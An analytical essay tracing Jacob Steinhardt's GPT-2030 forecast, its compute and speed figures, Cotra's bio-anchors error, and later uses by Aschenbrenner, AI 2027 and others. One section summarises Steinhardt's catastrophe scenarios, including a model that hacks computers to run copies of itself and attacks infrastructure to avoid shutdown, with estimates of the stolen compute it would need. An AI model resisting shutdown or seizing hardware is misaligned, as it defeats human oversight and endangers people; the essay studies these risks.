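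Steinhardt's 10²⁸ FLOP still looks reachable. It is 20 times Grok 4's training compute, and even if the record for training compute only doubled each year from mid-2026, it would reach 10²⁸ in late 2030. The hardware should exist well before then. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the whole site could do 10²⁸ in a little over two months.

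Growth in training compute may slow before 2030. About a third of the increase since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects that an end to this trend could slow growth after 2027 unless developers use more chips instead. Companies may also have the hardware for a 10²⁸ run but choose to use it for something else. That would affect the model's size more than the number of copies, because the same chips could still run the model.

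Steinhardt's forecast of speed has needed less revision. His figure of five times human speed is about 42 tokens a second. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI assumed that users expect at least 35 tokens a second, or 4.2 times human speed. Epoch AI didn't measure what customers will tolerate, but Steinhardt had based his figure on customers too. The setups Erdil judged the best value in 2025 were already faster than both figures.

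### The parameter that sank biological anchors

In February 2026, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examined why Cotra's date now seemed about twenty years too late. Cotra had been roughly right about how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

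Her 30% came mostly from one study, in which Hernandez and Brown compared six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match the 2012 model had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, equivalent to halving every 32 months, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark but not at transformative AI, which nobody had yet trained. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image model was an easy one. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other.

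The error compounds every year. From 2020 to 2030, Cotra's rate of 30% a year makes computation about 14 times more effective, while the actual rate of 200% a year makes it about 59,000 times more effective. Starting from Steinhardt's 10²⁸ FLOP, GPT-2030 would fall short of Cotra's median anchor by a factor of more than 160,000 at her rate and about 40 at the actual rate. Alexander reports that when John Crox put Epoch's newer figures into Davidson's version of the model, the estimated date for AI that matches humans moved from 2043 to 2030.

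The choice of anchors matters much less. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the one based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the answer.

Not everyone blames a single parameter. *Open Thread 422* highlights David Schneider-Joseph's objection to Cotra's estimate that AI was about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He argues that most of these would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, regardless of how good AI algorithms were at the time.

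Another commenter suspected that social pressure had kept Cotra's date respectable, and that she would have adjusted something else if the rate of algorithmic progress she assumed had been right. Alexander answered that she had little room to do so, because the study she used was practically the only one available. The commenter replied that Cotra's 2022 revision had shortened her timeline through about five changes, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Nobody can settle this from the model alone, but her estimate of algorithmic progress was far enough off to explain most of the forecast's error without social pressure.

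Steinhardt's method is less exposed to this mistake. He fixed the date, so faster algorithmic progress would mean a more capable or cheaper model in 2030. His forecasts of ability are based on test scores, so they already include some of that progress.

Steinhardt's estimate of how many copies of GPT-2030 could be run is based on a scaling law for a fixed way of training, so it doesn't account for better algorithms that give a smaller model the same ability. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Developers use some of those savings to build more capable models, but a company satisfied with the abilities Steinhardt described could run far more copies than he calculated.

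Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised Cotra's model as overconfident because it gave single fixed values to quantities as uncertain as algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Steinhardt did give ranges, and because his calculation takes a square root, a tenfold error in the size of the training run changes the number of copies only about threefold. But a tenfold error in how many tokens a piece of work takes changes the result tenfold, and in 2023 he had no trend from which to forecast that number.

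## Who used the forecast later, and for what?

Before Steinhardt, Cotra and Karnofsky had already used training hardware to estimate how many copies of a future AI could be put to work. The idea has since become common, so a later writer who imagines millions of fast AI workers may never have read his forecast. Its influence is certain only where a writer names him, and few such cases are known. One reader converted his numbers into an equivalent number of people, Steinhardt himself based catastrophe scenarios on them, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used his formula for trading the number of copies against their speed.

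### 1.8 million years as a number of people

One reader, writing for the effective altruism community, found the forecast's 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months hard to picture and calculated how many people it would take. Assuming eight-hour days, five days a week and 50 weeks a year, the reader got about 40 million, which is nearly the whole labour force of Germany and more than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers.

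The number of people depends on what a year of work means. Steinhardt's year is 8,760 hours of thinking day and night, so 1.8 million years come to 15.8 billion hours. A person who works 2,000 hours a year works 400 hours in 2.4 months, so matching that total in the same time would take about 39 million people. If the 1.8 million years were ordinary working years of 2,000 hours, it would take only 9 million. The reader's conversion fits Steinhardt's definition, though "years of work" is easy to read as ordinary working years.

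The answer also depends on the developer's hardware. Chips that took 1.2 years to train the model could run it to do the work of only about 6.6 million people at a time.

The same reader compared GPT-2030's 2,500 years of learning per day with how much various groups of people study or work in a day. All the world's PhD students together study for a little over 8,000 years, and all AI researchers work for nearly 200. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together worked for less than three. GPT-2030 would therefore do about a third as much learning as the PhD students and over ten times as much work as the AI researchers. The reader also wrote that it would do "thousands of times" the work of the three companies, but by the figures given it would do about 940 times as much.

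These comparisons treat learning and work as one quantity, but the forecast gives them different rates. The 2,500 years of learning a day assume a million copies running at human speed, while 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months is about 25,000 years a day. At that rate, GPT-2030 would do over 100 times the work of all AI researchers combined.

A commenter objected that hours of work do not convert into results at a fixed rate. Doubling the hours may clear twice as much rubble, but it doesn't produce twice as many scientific breakthroughs. Expressing the forecast in terms of human workers makes it easier to picture, but what the work would achieve remains just as uncertain.

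### Steinhardt's own catastrophe scenarios

In November 2023 Steinhardt returned to his hypothetical model in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, which describes four ways such a system could cause a catastrophe. Readers paid less attention to this piece than to the forecast. On LessWrong, where he posts as jsteinhardt, the forecast has 185 points and 43 comments, and the later piece has 50 points and five comments.

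In the first scenario, a model trained to look for information becomes fixated on the task, breaks into other computers to run more copies of itself, and attacks infrastructure so that people can't shut it down. In the second, companies compete by making their AI systems more and more ruthless, until one system tries to eliminate its competitors by force. The third begins with a government cyberattack whose software spreads far beyond its target. In the fourth, terrorists use a stolen biology model to create a virus. In two of the four, a model pursues goals nobody intended, without anyone misusing it, so they cover the misalignment risk that Kokotajlo had found missing from the forecast.

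The scenarios assume a more capable system than the one described in the forecast. Steinhardt called this system "GPT2030++" and gave it human-level planning, decision-making and understanding of the world, in addition to GPT-2030's speed, skills and ability to be copied. His median date for such a system was 2035, so citing the scenarios as his prediction for 2030 places them five years too early.

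He put the chance that something like each scenario is possible at between 3% and 20%. The chance that it will happen is lower, since a system would also have to attempt it and succeed.

The forecast's numbers matter most in the first scenario. Steinhardt assumed that the model would need at most 10¹⁴ operations per token, about six times his median estimate for 2030, and that a person thinks at roughly four tokens a second. Stolen hardware doing 10¹⁸ operations a second could then run 2,500 copies at human speed, which together would do nearly 50 years of thinking in a week. In June he had assumed that people think about twice as fast, and at that rate the same hardware would run only 1,200 copies.

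Systems engineers told Steinhardt that spreading a large model over hacked consumer machines would waste about 99.9% of their computing power. An attacker would then need 10²¹ operations a second, but Steinhardt's highest estimate for such a network was just under 10²⁰. One engineer added that each token might take a second or more. A copy that slow would think at a quarter of human speed at best, while the scenario assumes 5 times human speed. The engineers thought smaller data centres were a more plausible target, and Steinhardt calculated that 30% of the chips known to belong to one cloud company in 2023 would already provide enough computing power.

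A reader asked why he had assumed only five times human speed when his own formula allowed much more. The reply was that an attacker with a couple of thousand copies would not want to trade them for speed, since running four times faster would leave only an eighth as many. The speed-up might also need connections between chips that an attacker could not rearrange.

Working through the details moderately lowered Steinhardt's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because the hacking and bioweapon scenarios turned out to be harder than he had expected. Two biologists he consulted leaned towards thinking the exact virus scenario was infeasible, though they thought other routes to a deadly virus were more likely to work. He judged economic competition and the runaway cyberattack to be the most plausible of the four scenarios.

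### Aschenbrenner's million researchers

Steinhardt thanked Aschenbrenner for feedback on the draft of the forecast, and thanked him again in the catastrophe scenarios. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he expected AI to be able to automate AI research by about 2027 and to become vastly smarter than people soon afterwards, perhaps within a year. He cites Steinhardt in a footnote to the second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*.

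The footnote concerns speed. Aschenbrenner calculated the size of his AI workforce differently from Steinhardt, starting from prices. He assumed that tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100 would be available for running models in 2027, at about a dollar an hour each. A dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, so he estimated that the chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. Assuming that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, he got about 200 million human-equivalents, or 100 million after setting aside half the chips for experiments.

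This method assumes that a token from the best model will cost about as much in 2027 as it did in 2024. Aschenbrenner reasoned that better algorithms would cancel out the cost of bigger models. Steinhardt expected the computation per token to rise, but Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 fits Aschenbrenner's assumption better so far.

Aschenbrenner used Steinhardt's formula to estimate how much faster these researchers could run. In the formula, an operator replaces k³ copies with one that runs k² times faster. Aschenbrenner started from 5 times human speed and set k at about 5. He wrote that the developer could then run about 1 million researchers at about 100 times human speed.

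Aschenbrenner's own numbers, put into the formula, give far fewer than a million researchers. If 100 million human-equivalents come from copies running at 5 times human speed, there are 20 million copies. With k = 5, one faster copy replaces every 125, leaving 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed. Together they do the work of 20 million people, a fifth of the original total, as the formula requires. Aschenbrenner's million researchers at 100 times human speed do the work of 100 million, so his version does not reduce the total work in exchange for the extra speed.

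Steinhardt's figure of one million works if the 100 million are copies that already run at 5 times human speed, since dividing 100 million by 125 gives 800,000. But then the workforce before copies are traded for speed would equal 500 million people, five times what he derived from prices. His main text, which describes 100 million human-equivalents "and soon after at 10x+ human speed", doesn't make clear which he meant.

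Aschenbrenner also wrote that the formula works in theory "even for k of 100 or more". Steinhardt had made that claim about the speed-up, which is k², so a k of 100 would mean a speed-up of 10,000. The slip doesn't affect Aschenbrenner's example, which uses a k of about 5.

His conclusion also doesn't depend on the exact number of researchers. Even 20 million human-equivalents would far outnumber the few hundred people he had in mind at a leading laboratory. He expected algorithmic improvements to add more speed than the trade would, and he thought computing power for experiments would be the main limit on progress. He claimed only a tenfold acceleration from a millionfold increase in research effort.

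Situational Awareness leaves out the limit on autonomy that Steinhardt had stressed most. Its automated researchers choose the experiments themselves, a job that Steinhardt had left to people. Steinhardt's formula doesn't cover whether they can do that job, so citing it doesn't support that part of the argument.

### AI 2027 and its supplements

Kokotajlo, whose comments on the forecast were among the most probing, later co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its introduction lists trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback and earlier forecasting successes among the things that informed the scenario, but the list is too general to show whether Steinhardt's forecast also informed it.

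The supplement *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) discusses two related models, Davidson's and Epoch's GATE, and uses a version of Davidson's assumptions about diminishing returns. It does not include Steinhardt's forecast in that discussion. Davidson is at least an indirect link, since he too commented on Steinhardt's draft. The other relevant supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), covers the same topics as Steinhardt's estimates of copies and speed but does not name him.

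Dean's method differs enough to suggest that he worked independently. He started from how fast chips can read data from memory, because generating each token requires reading the model's parameters. He also assigned only 6% of the leading company's computing power to running AI researchers, whereas Steinhardt counted all the hardware used for training.

Dean and Steinhardt also disagree about how many copies of a model a developer must give up to run each one faster. For 1,000 units of a hypothetical 2027 chip, Dean calculated that a developer could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. That is a 30-fold increase in speed with 440 times fewer copies, while Steinhardt's formula predicts only 164 times fewer. In Dean's fast arrangement, only ten copies share each reading of the model's parameters, so each token needs about 15 times as much data from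 memory. Dean chose these settings as extremes, and those in between may sacrifice fewer copies for a given gain in speed, but his figures suggest that very high speeds reduce the number of copies more than Steinhardt's formula implies.

Dean settled on about 300,000 copies at around 20 times human speed for early 2027. He expected about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of that year. However, his detailed table for the last quarter of 2027 lists 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second, or about 32 times human speed on his scale.

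### How fast does a person think?

All these workforce estimates depend on an assumed rate of human thought, and the writers assumed very different rates. Dean equated 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that humans think at 10 words a second. At Steinhardt's ratio of four tokens to three words, that is 800 tokens a minute, eight times the rate Aschenbrenner assumed.

The choice affects speeds as well as numbers. GPT-4 ran at human speed on Steinhardt's scale but at 5 times human speed on Aschenbrenner's, and Aschenbrenner used that higher figure as his starting point.

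The table shows how each workforce estimate changes when only the human rate varies. The machines produce the same number of tokens in every row.

| Assumed human rate (tokens a minute) | GPT-2030's work (years) | Aschenbrenner's workforce (human-equivalents) | AI 2027's workforce, early 2027 (human-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Situational Awareness) | 9 million | 100 million | 41 million |
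| 240 (*GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*) | 3.8 million | 42 million | 17 million |
| 500 (Steinhardt, June 2023) | 1.8 million | 20 million | 8.3 million |
| 800 (Dean) | 1.1 million | 12.5 million | 5.2 million |

Aschenbrenner's workforce is about 17 times as large as Dean's by each writer's own figures. Most of that difference comes from their use of different units, and on a common scale Aschenbrenner's is only about 2.4 times as large.

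"100 times human speed" also means different things to different writers. It is 167 tokens a second for Aschenbrenner, 833 for Steinhardt and about 1,330 for Dean. Erdil estimates that some well-known models could have reached Aschenbrenner's speed on Nvidia's H100 chips, but that none could have reached Steinhardt's.

These rates leave out the extra tokens that models use on long tasks, but Kokotajlo and Lifland included them. They expected 200,000 copies writing 400 tokens a second to do the same amount of work as 50,000 agents that each finish tasks at 30 times the speed of the best people. That is about 3,200 tokens for each minute of expert human work. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 on software tasks imply between 1,700 and 17,000, so their estimate is in the lower part of that range. At GPT-5's rates, Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers would do the work of between 600,000 and 6 million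 people.

### Similar pictures without a citation

The best-known picture of many fast copies of an AI model working at once is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei imagined a developer using its training hardware to run millions of copies of a model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Steinhardt had also started from the training hardware, and his figures were similar, with 1.8 million copies and speeds of 5 to 125 times human.

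But the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Karnofsky had published the argument that the hardware used to train a model could run many copies of it in 2022, and anyone at an AI company could work out the number of copies from the company's own plans for new chips. Amodei's geniuses are also more capable than GPT-2030. They can work on their own for days or weeks and outperform Nobel laureates in most fields, whereas Steinhardt expected GPT-2030 to be superhuman at some tasks and fail in simple ways at others.

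Government reports about 2030 share even less with the forecast. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios* describes five possible futures, grouped by whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates rapidly by 2030. They also differ in how widely people adopt AI, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. Steinhardt gave numerical estimates for one main path and did not forecast adoption across the economy or international cooperation. The shared year doesn't indicate a connection, since 2030 is a natural date for any medium-term forecast. All the known citations come from people already involved in the debate over AI risk, and none is in a government paper.
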